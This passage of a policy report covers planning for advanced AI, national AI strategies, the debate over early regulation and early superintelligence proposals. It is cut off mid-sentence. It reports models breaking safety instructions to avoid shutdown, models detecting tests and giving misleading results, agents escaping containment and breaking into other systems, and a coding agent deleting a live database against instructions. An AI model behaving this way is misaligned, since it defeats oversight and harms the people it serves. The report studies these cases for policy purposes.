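# Planning ahead for advanced AI: policy proposals and what national AI strategies do

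## What it means to plan ahead for advanced AI

Planning ahead for advanced AI means deciding in advance what a government will do when someone builds AI systems more capable than people. A plan might set the test result at which a regulator stops a model's release, give an agency the power to order the stop, and assign responsibilities in case the developer cannot comply. Governments already make plans like this for floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. The practice is new for AI, and researchers and officials disagree about whether acting early is wise.

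### The systems in question

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group with international contributors, also includes the agents and robots that companies build on those models. It sets no fixed threshold for training compute, the processing power used to train a model. A rule that set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run, would cover large models but miss a smaller one that becomes dangerous only after someone connects it to the right tools.

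*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term has an agreed test. The World Internet Conference, for example, would call a system superintelligent if it matched the best human performance in important domains, but many people would call that system AGI.

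An American federal document that mentions "Super Intelligence" may not discuss systems that surpass people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Usage is still uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, while the White House applied the new name to, among other things, a technology competition for children. This report capitalizes "Super Intelligence" only when it refers to the official American term.

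*Loss of control* occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes a malfunction that an engineer can end by cutting the power. The report also describes a passive form, in which no system resists people, but they lose control gradually by relying on AI for so many decisions. The two forms call for different plans, because an order to shut down a rogue model does not help a ministry whose staff can no longer pay pensions without AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had circumvented controls and affected real infrastructure, and Anthropic disclosed that badly configured tests had let its models reach outside systems. Both cases look more like failures of containment than loss of control in the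 full sense.

By late 2026 the most capable AI models can both answer questions and carry out tasks. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and companies connect the same models to code, databases and business software so that they work as agents, completing multi-step tasks with little supervision. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks leading agents can finish doubles every four to seven months. METR, an evaluation group that measures this, now cautions that its estimates are highly uncertain for tasks that take a human more than 16 hours. Frontier models match or beat human scores on a range of benchmarks, and they have carried out multi-step cyberattacks on their own in test networks without active defenders. But the panel found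 no reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control, and some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

### What a national AI strategy is, and what it is not

A *national AI strategy* is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. Canada and China issued early ones in 2017, focused mainly on science and industry. According to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), a second wave in 2018–2020 added ethics, the workforce and public services, and strategies since 2021 have given more space to risk management and implementation details. Strategies still typically focus on the economy. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (Ethos, 2025), an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, describes plans to invest where a country has an advantage, retrain workers and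 improve public services. Germany wants "AI made in Germany" to be a mark of quality, and the United Arab Emirates wants to be an AI destination by 2031.

More than 60 countries have a national AI strategy, according to Ethos in January 2025 and Azin and Zandhessami in July. That figure is best read as a minimum, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* maps newer strategies in countries such as Ethiopia, Nepal and Jamaica, with others under way in Mexico and South Africa, though it gives no total. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists over 1,300 entries from more than 80 jurisdictions in its database, according to *Introducing GAIIN*, but these include policy initiatives of every sort, and one country can have dozens.

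Richer countries are more likely to have a national AI strategy. By 2023, two thirds of developed economies had one, compared with 30% of developing countries and 12% of the least developed, according to UN trade figures republished by eTrade for all. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* puts the current share for developing countries at under a third. This is so close to the 2023 figure that it may rest on the same data. If so, it would leave out the new strategies of 2024, more than half of which came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI.

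Counting national AI strategies measures what governments intend to do. Stanford HAI warns that its map records the strategies governments have published, not how well they have carried them out. An older Brookings study, *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, compared stated aims with conditions in each country and found that some governments promising AI in public services lacked the means to deliver it.

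Advance planning could also appear in documents other than a strategy. A strategy sets out aims and sometimes assigns money, but it places no duty on companies, and the next government can drop it. A law creates duties and the power to enforce them. Examples include the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026.

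A *safety framework* is usually a company document that specifies which safeguards a developer will apply when its models reach certain thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into legal requirements. An *emergency plan* covers the hours after something has gone wrong. It specifies who alerts whom, who may disconnect a data centre, and which services to restore first.

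A government may produce several of these documents, and they need not agree. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* classed the United States as growth-oriented based on its 2025 AI Action Plan, a broad strategy, but noted that the thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country differently. Anyone who reads only the strategy can misjudge a government in either direction.

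### Three ways of governing a technology

Governments can respond to harm after it occurs, monitor a technology and adjust the rules as evidence comes in, or decide on measures before any harm occurs. Each approach suits a different kind of risk.

Reacting to harm after it happens works when the damage is limited and somebody can repair it. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted one customer's live database even though the customer had asked it to pause changes. The platform then made later customers safer by adding safeguards, including separating test databases from live ones.

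Adaptive governance suits harms that build up slowly, because it depends on having time between the first evidence and serious damage. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, an AI tutor that could give answers outright improved their practice work in mathematics. After the researchers took it away, the same students scored about 17% lower on exams than students who had never had it. A school system that monitors such results has time to change how it uses the tool.

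Advance planning is for cases where there may be no time to work out a response after a problem appears. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences, and recommends rapid response for urgent but local harms and long-term monitoring for gradual ones. Where harm could be both fast and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a means of shutdown ready. It wants these safeguards emphasized especially for advances that could lead toward superintelligence.

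This third approach, *anticipatory governance*, takes its name from technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. David Guston, Daniel Sarewitz and colleagues at Arizona State University developed the idea in the 2000s, largely through work on nanotechnology, when few products existed and nobody knew which harms would prove real. They used the term for a capacity, spread through society, to think through several possible futures rather than forecast one, to involve the public, and to bring social scientists into laboratories early enough to influence the research.

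In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unknown, and that control has become slow and expensive by the time those effects are clear. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

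Writers on AI policy tend to use the term more narrowly than Guston did, for measures that a government settles before a risk has materialised. Advance planning has that narrower meaning here. Such planning can still respond to evidence, because a government can write a rule in advance that commits it to a certain action if and when a model shows a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues call such rules *if-then commitments*.

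Studying the future does not by itself change policy. Azin and Zandhessami, reviewing earlier research, report that foresight exercises influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation, and that few of the exercises linked their findings to any policy instrument.

### The five tests

To tell a forecast or an expression of concern from a plan, this reference puts the same five questions to every government.

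1. Does the government name the risk? "The risks of AI" is too vague, since it could mean biased hiring software. Loss of control, or AI that outstrips human ability, is specific enough.
2. Has it set a trigger? A trigger is a measurable event or capability level that sets off an action agreed beforehand.
3. Has it made a particular body responsible for watching the trigger and acting on it?
4. Does that body have legal power to act, including against a company that refuses?
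5. Has the government prepared a response, so that officials know what to do on the day?

These tests were devised for this reference, and no government has adopted them. Other measures exist, such as the Government AI Readiness Index by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy Oxford Insights, which scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. It measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and preparation for new security risks is one part of one of its six pillars. A country can rank near the top because of its computing infrastructure and skilled workers, even if it has no plan for superintelligence.

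The World Internet Conference comes closer. It rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery, about a quarter for incident reporting, and roughly a fifth for limiting what deployed systems may do. More countries are therefore set up to monitor risks than to act on them. But the ratings cover fraud and deepfakes as well as catastrophic risks, so a country may earn a good mark for emergency response with a plan that would be useless against a system nobody can switch off. The five tests avoid this problem by following one risk through the whole chain.

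Two invented sentences show how they work. The first could come from almost any strategy:

> The government recognises that highly capable AI may one day escape human control, and will follow developments closely with its international partners.

The second would be unusual anywhere:

> To guard against loss of control, the AI Safety Office will use its powers under the AI Security Act to suspend any model that disables its own shutdown in more than 1% of official trials. It will then start the emergency plan it rehearses each year with network operators.

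| Test | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Pass: escape from human control | Pass: loss of control |
| Trigger | Fail: no event or level obliges anyone to act | Pass: more than one disabled shutdown per hundred trials |
| Responsible body | Fail: "the government" is no one in particular | Pass: the AI Safety Office |
| Legal power | Fail: none mentioned | Pass: suspension under the AI Security Act |
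| Prepared response | Fail: following developments is not a response | Pass: a rehearsed emergency plan |

Small changes to the second sentence would undo the plan. If it left out the Act, the suspension would be only a request, and the plan would depend on the developer's goodwill. If "more than one of every hundred official trials" became "unacceptably dangerous", officials and company lawyers would have to argue over what that meant just when they needed to act.

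Governments seldom put all this in one sentence. The risk may appear in a strategy, the power in a statute and the response in a civil emergency manual, so the tests apply to a government's whole published record. The tests cannot detect secret plans.

A plan that passes this test may still not work. Suspending an open-weight model achieves little, because anyone can download its trained parameters and no order can recall the copies. A suspension may also never be triggered, since a model that behaves well for a hundred official trials would not reach the threshold. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results.

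## Arguments for acting before the danger is visible, and against

Researchers who agree on most of the facts about AI still disagree about whether governments should act on dangers that are not yet visible. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor have published opposing arguments, though all three belonged to the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

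### The case for acting early

The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be irreversible.
2. The institutions that could prevent them take years to build.
3. Competing companies and countries cannot slow down alone.
4. Clear evidence of the danger may arrive too late to use.

The conclusion is that governments should settle some measures, and set up the bodies to carry them out, before the evidence is conclusive.

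Irreversibility matters because most policy relies on correcting mistakes. A government that regulates a medicine badly can see the results and change the rule. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not correct the mistake. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the argument depends only on there being a real chance that it could.

The claim that institutions take years to build has good support. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025. Controls on nuclear weapons took longer. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose a similar regime for AI, point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that nuclear controls required an international agency, a treaty and decades of diplomacy.

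The claim about competition is too strong, because a leading company can slow down a little by itself. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic has put off the main training run of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. But Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. That request makes most sense if the company doubts it could hold back for long while its rivals carried on.

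The worry that evidence will come too late is one half of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. They expect evidence to lag partly because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Developers have already had to make release decisions without proof. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. But the dilemma alone does not favour early action, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

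### What two years of delay could mean

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, measures how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete on its own. It expresses length as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

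Suppose the doubling time is five months and a legislature needs 24 months to turn a proposal into law. The capability then doubles 4.8 times before the law takes effect:

2^(24/5) = 2^4.8 ≈ 28

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Growth of 28-fold would turn 16 minutes into about seven and a half hours. Legislators who had a model of the first kind in mind would end up regulating one that can do tasks nearly a full working day long. At the same rate, a six-week pause like Anthropic's corresponds to about 21% growth.

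The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and found slower rates, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
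| Lyptus, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| The rounded figure used above | 5 months | 28-fold |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |

All these figures assume that growth stays exponential at a constant rate. AISI warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so they can barely measure the newest models. A 28-fold increase in task length also does not mean a 28-fold increase in danger, because the tasks are self-contained exercises, while real networks have people defending them.

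So far the estimates have been too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after February, did far better than the trend implied. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

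The example also depends on the political assumption that the law stays tied to the model its drafters knew. A law can instead refer to a test result and let an agency update the test. Legislators would still need two years to pass such a law, but it would not be out of date when it took effect.

### A decision under uncertainty

Delay matters only if reducing the risk is worth the cost. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. Early action would cut its probability by 40%, and late action by 10%. Early action would cost 2 units, with a 50% chance that the early rules fit badly and cost another 5.

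If *p* is the probability of the disaster, early action prevents an extra 30% of an expected loss of 1,000*p*:

Extra benefit = (0.40 − 0.10) × 1,000 × *p* = 300*p*

Extra cost = 2 + (0.50 × 5) = 4.5

Early action costs 4.5. It is worth 6 if the risk is 2% but only 3 if the risk is 1%, so it is better than waiting only when the risk is above 1.5%.

These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about AI policy would replace different ones. Changing one at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

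| Change | Early action pays above a risk of |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| The disaster costs 10,000 | 0.15% |
| Badly fitting rules cost 50 | 9% |
| Late action cuts the risk by 30% | 4.5% |
| Early rules always fit | 0.67% |

The probability is the most disputed input. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage as an example of the attitude it opposes. Narayanan and Kapoor have a point, because when a shift from 1% to 2% reverses the decision and nobody can tell the two apart, the formula's result mostly reflects the user's prior opinion. But a government must still choose without an estimate, and if it accepts the other numbers and decides to wait, it is acting as if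 the risk were below 1.5%.

Another problem is that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any risk above zero justifies any expense, and the calculation stops being useful.

The 40% figure gets less attention, though the rest of the example depends on it. Nobody has measured how well early rules would work against systems that do not exist. If they worked no better than late ones, acting early would have no benefit at any level of risk. The example favors waiting by assuming that late action costs nothing, though emergency measures are rarely cheap.

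One response is to choose measures that do little damage if the danger never comes. Fist and Khan take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it would speed up AI or whether it would bring severe risks. They still think some preparation is justified. In the example, a measure with no risk of misfitting would be worth taking if the probability of the danger were above 0.67%.

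### The Collingridge dilemma

People who cite the Collingridge dilemma against early action stress its first half, that nobody knows what to control while a technology is still easy to control. For example, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents. An early rule on superintelligence could fit the eventual technology just as badly, and companies would still have to obey it.

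That history also supports acting early. A bill was already moving through the EU's institutions, so legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to it instead of starting a new one.

David Collingridge recommended making decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than waiting or relying on better forecasting, which he thought would not solve the problem. For AI, this might mean a law that expires unless the legislature renews it, or a threshold that an agency can move. A duty to report test results is easy to repeal, but a licensing authority is harder to undo once it has staff and a budget and companies have paid to comply. Collingridge's approach therefore works well for light measures but less well for the heavy ones that some people want in order to prevent a catastrophe.

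### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case against drastic early measures. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it and organisations have to learn to use them, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They think that people will stay in control and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. If they are right, drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable machines would make things much worse.

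Kapoor and Narayanan recommend *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing patches. Anyone can download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match, and such tools have long existed, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. The same approach could work against biological attacks. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

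They argue that restriction is brittle. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation for longer would require increasingly tight control over what people may publish. The American government tried something like this with encryption software, and even criminally investigated a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

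They accept some precautions but want a higher bar for measures that respond to harms nobody has demonstrated, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. They set a low bar for voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders useful time.

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's, agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They acknowledge that the worms temporarily upset that balance, and that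 schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

Resilience also depends on people being able to recover. That is a reasonable assumption for a cyberattack on a hospital, but much less so for an AI system nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor can set that case aside because they think it unlikely, but a government that puts the chance at 2% would still have to plan for it.

The two sides are also closer than they sound, because resilience requires advance planning too. Hospitals will have better defences on the day of an attack only if someone pays for them beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

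In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very fast progress and saw no need to look beyond the world they described. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they now also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. A government could use such a measurement to trigger action if it had agreed beforehand what to do when the result changed.

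### Evidence-based policy

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed that governments should have stronger evidence of risk before adopting policies that commit them to more. They called for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and for a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar reasoning when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science.

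Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong proof before acting can keep that proof from being gathered. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

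Casper and colleagues also say that requests for more evidence in the AI debate resemble those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years calling for more research as a way to postpone regulation. They point out that Bommasani's article had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The authors later added a note saying that some affiliations were missing, but did not list them. This is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it does not refute it, since some requests for more evidence are sincere and some are correct.

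In practice, the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what a developer may build from rules about what it must document and disclose. They want governments to start with disclosure, because it produces the evidence that any later restriction would need. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour a model registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in either. Researchers from many countries endorsed the general idea in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, where they ask policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers.

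The remaining dispute is over what to do if the reports are alarming but inconclusive. Bommasani's standard would rule out a highly committal response then. Anyone who accepts the four premises would say that early powers are meant for exactly this situation.

### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists think the greater danger is that governments will slow AI down, whenever they act. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) takes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as the movement's representative text. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, that everything good follows from growth, and that markets discover by trial and error what no planner could foresee. He also argues that if AI is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved. Other accelerationists add that regulation would give rival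 countries an advantage.

In the worked example, this argument means raising the loss from bad rules from 5 units to 50. Early action is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 9%. The argument is serious wherever a rule would hold back useful medicine or research, and an honest calculation includes those losses.

This argument is weaker as a case against all preparation. Rehearsing an emergency plan, for example, doesn't delay any product. Markets also provide little information about harms to people outside the transaction, such as the customers of a company that someone else's AI agent attacks. RAND, an American research organisation, also disputes the idea that safety and national advantage conflict. It describes AI competition as five related races, including one to manage large-scale risk, and argues that AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after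 accidents, misuse and disruption.

### Present harms and concentrated power

Other critics want more regulation of AI, but for harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. Many regard talk of extinction as a distraction, and some see it as a political manoeuvre that benefits the technology industry.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that depended on machines becoming conscious. Few of the papers examined who owns the infrastructure or how much power large technology companies hold. The reviewers conclude that such speculation harms efforts to regulate AI's existing problems, and they want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how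 people build and use AI now.

The review is good evidence about the journal literature up to September 2024, the date of its search. It is less informative about the wider field because it excludes preprints and company reports, where much of the technical research on AI safety appears. Weak papers about conscious machines do not undermine laboratory findings that models behave differently when they are being tested.

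The evidence is mixed on whether attention to frontier risks displaces other concerns. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact from the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on frontier risks, which is the shift critics complain about. They did so partly because other bodies, including the United Nations panel, were covering the broader concerns. Some measures address both frontier risks and these broader concerns. For example, an independent auditor with access to a company's records could look for a discriminatory hiring system as well as a model that evades its safeguards. But the two compete when a regulator has only one team of inspectors to assign.

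The objection that regulation concentrates power is harder to answer. A costly licence favours companies that can afford one, and a government that decides who may train large models gains much control over speech and research. Exempting small developers would help them compete but would not address the government's control. But doing nothing leaves decisions about the most capable systems with the handful of companies that build them.

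### The incidents of summer 2026

The containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 are a limited test of whether warnings arrive in time. Agents at both companies escaped supposedly secure internal environments and broke into other companies' systems, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were right about the speed, but they were worried about hostile states and other attackers using AI. In July the agents at OpenAI acted without any such attacker, so a government that had prepared only for those attackers would have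 been watching for the wrong threat.

The incidents lend some support to the case for waiting. They came to light before anything irreparable had happened, and they gave governments a kind of evidence that had previously come mostly from laboratories.

Less reassuringly, the companies whose agents were involved were also the main source of information about them. Details of how OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together emerged only after the first reports, and in August members of Congress were still demanding urgent action to find out what had happened. The British and American governments worked out their responses afterwards. By October, the meaning of the evidence was also in dispute. That month, Archer and Suhendra (2026) rejected the most alarming reading in the title of their essay, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, though they agreed that AI systems pose risks.

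In the decision example, warnings like these are a reason to raise the estimate of how much late action would reduce the risk. If they let a government that acts late cut the risk by 30% instead of 10%, early action is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4.5%. But late action works that well only if officials can obtain the facts from a company within days and order it to stop. A legislature has to grant those powers before the incident.

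## Early policy proposals on superintelligence, 2012 to 2020

The first detailed policy proposals on superintelligence came from a small group of philosophers, computer scientists and futurists. They had no frontier models to test, so they argued from the history of other technologies, economics and the goals a very capable machine might have. Most academics at the time did not regard AGI as a serious threat.

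### Five things society could do

Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed existing proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They distinguished actions society could take from ways of constraining the AI itself, then grouped the societal proposals into five classes and assessed each one.

| Class | Example | Verdict |
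|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is far off | Unreasonable |
| Integrate AI into society | Bind humans and AGIs by the same property law | Works only if safe AGIs already exist |
| Regulate research | Let review boards restrict dangerous projects | Generally supportive, but the best method is unclear |
| Enhance humans | Copy human minds into computers ("uploading") | Might buy time, but probably not a solution |
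| Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI, or limit computer hardware | Not viable |

They argue that doing nothing makes sense only to someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that early work would achieve little, or that human extinction would not matter. They compare the problem with asteroids. Even a pessimistic estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years gives a chance of just under 0.1% per century, yet scientists still think prevention is worth studying. The comparison supports funding research, but it does not show that governments should impose restrictions, which cost far more than research.

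The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for integrating AGIs into society. He argued that if AGIs respect property rights, people could live like pensioners, who keep their wealth even though younger people could band together and take it. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the number of British working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had made their labour worth less than their feed. A much cleverer trader could also ruin people through a series of legal bargains. Human police could not enforce the rules against AGIs for long, so the proposal would need trustworthy AGIs as enforcers, which leaves the original problem of how to build them.

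The most detailed plan for regulation they found was a treaty proposed by a writer named Wilson. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and if so, member states would have to regulate or suspend it. Of the early proposals, this one comes closest to passing the five tests, although its trigger is a judgement rather than a measurement.

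The survey lists serious obstacles to any such treaty. A single country that refused to join might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the military value of AGI would tempt members to cheat. Governments might also wait for an "AGI Sputnik", a breakthrough that convinced the public, and human-level AGI could then arrive before negotiations finished. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation anyway, because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. Some writers they cite thought AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme, but Sotala and Yampolskiy guessed that cutting-edge work might need investments large enough to notice. So far they have been right, since training a frontier model takes very large data centres.

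Relinquishment was rejected because no society has permanently given up a technology as general as AGI. Supporters of a ban cited Japan, which renounced firearms in the 1600s, but Japan had taken them up again by the Second World War. The rejection was too broad because it also covered a suggestion by the writer Gwern Branwen, who pointed out that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive factories that regulators could easily find. Controlling a supply chain is a different task from suppressing an idea, so the suggestion should have been judged separately.

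### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The survey went to press too early to cover *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Most of the book explains how a superintelligence might arise and why it would be hard to control, but a late chapter discusses strategy.

One of its main ideas is *differential technological development*, a principle Bostrom first proposed in 2002. It holds that governments, funders and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies, especially ones that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up technologies that protect against them. Applied to AI, this means learning how to control a superintelligence before anyone can build one. Bostrom worried, for example, that faster hardware might let developers reach powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding of what they had made.

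Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even if everything that can be built eventually will be, the order still matters, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the weapon. Knowing which technologies to favour is a harder problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that better communication networks would give a hostile AI more machines to break into but might also be harder to attack. Bostrom admits that the principle is difficult to apply and relies on clear cases. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power does not justify making bombs easier to build. AI has fewer clear cases. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to both attackers and defenders.

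The book also explains how racing erodes safety, using a model that Bostrom developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Each team gives up some performance to make its AI safer, and the team with the best remaining performance wins:

Performance = capability − cost of safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team has a capability of 10 and its only rival has 7. If the leader knows this, it can sacrifice almost 3 points for safety and still win, even if the rival sacrifices nothing. If both teams have 10, whichever sacrifices less wins, so both end up sacrificing nothing. A lead therefore allows for caution only if the leader knows about it, since a team that wrongly believes its rival is at 9.9 will sacrifice almost nothing.

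Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger of an AI race tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are close to their rivals take fewer precautions. A rule requiring every company to publish its progress could therefore increase the danger in a tight race.

Bostrom's remedy is for teams to collaborate, because they would then have less reason to hurry, could share what they learn about safety and would be less likely to fight over the result. He did not want a formal joint project straight away, partly because it might speed up AI development. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Bostrom (2017) recommended openness "for now", while laying the foundations for trusted leading groups to pool their research later and withhold dangerous results.

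As a first step, Nick Bostrom proposed the *common good principle*, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely held ethical ideals. A company could give the principle some force by promising to share out any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. A company gives up almost nothing by promising this today, because hardly any expect to earn that much, so the promise is easier to obtain now than after one company has won. However, the winner might by then be too powerful for anyone to enforce its promise.

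### Policy as a direction of travel

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) tried to say something useful to people who disagree about politics and will also disagree about what a good future with superintelligence looks like. They list *desiderata*, qualities that deserve more weight in policy on superintelligence than in ordinary policy.

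They state these as directions of change. If *X* is the emphasis a person now gives to some goal, and *Y* stands for the special circumstances of superintelligence, the emphasis the person should give it in those circumstances is

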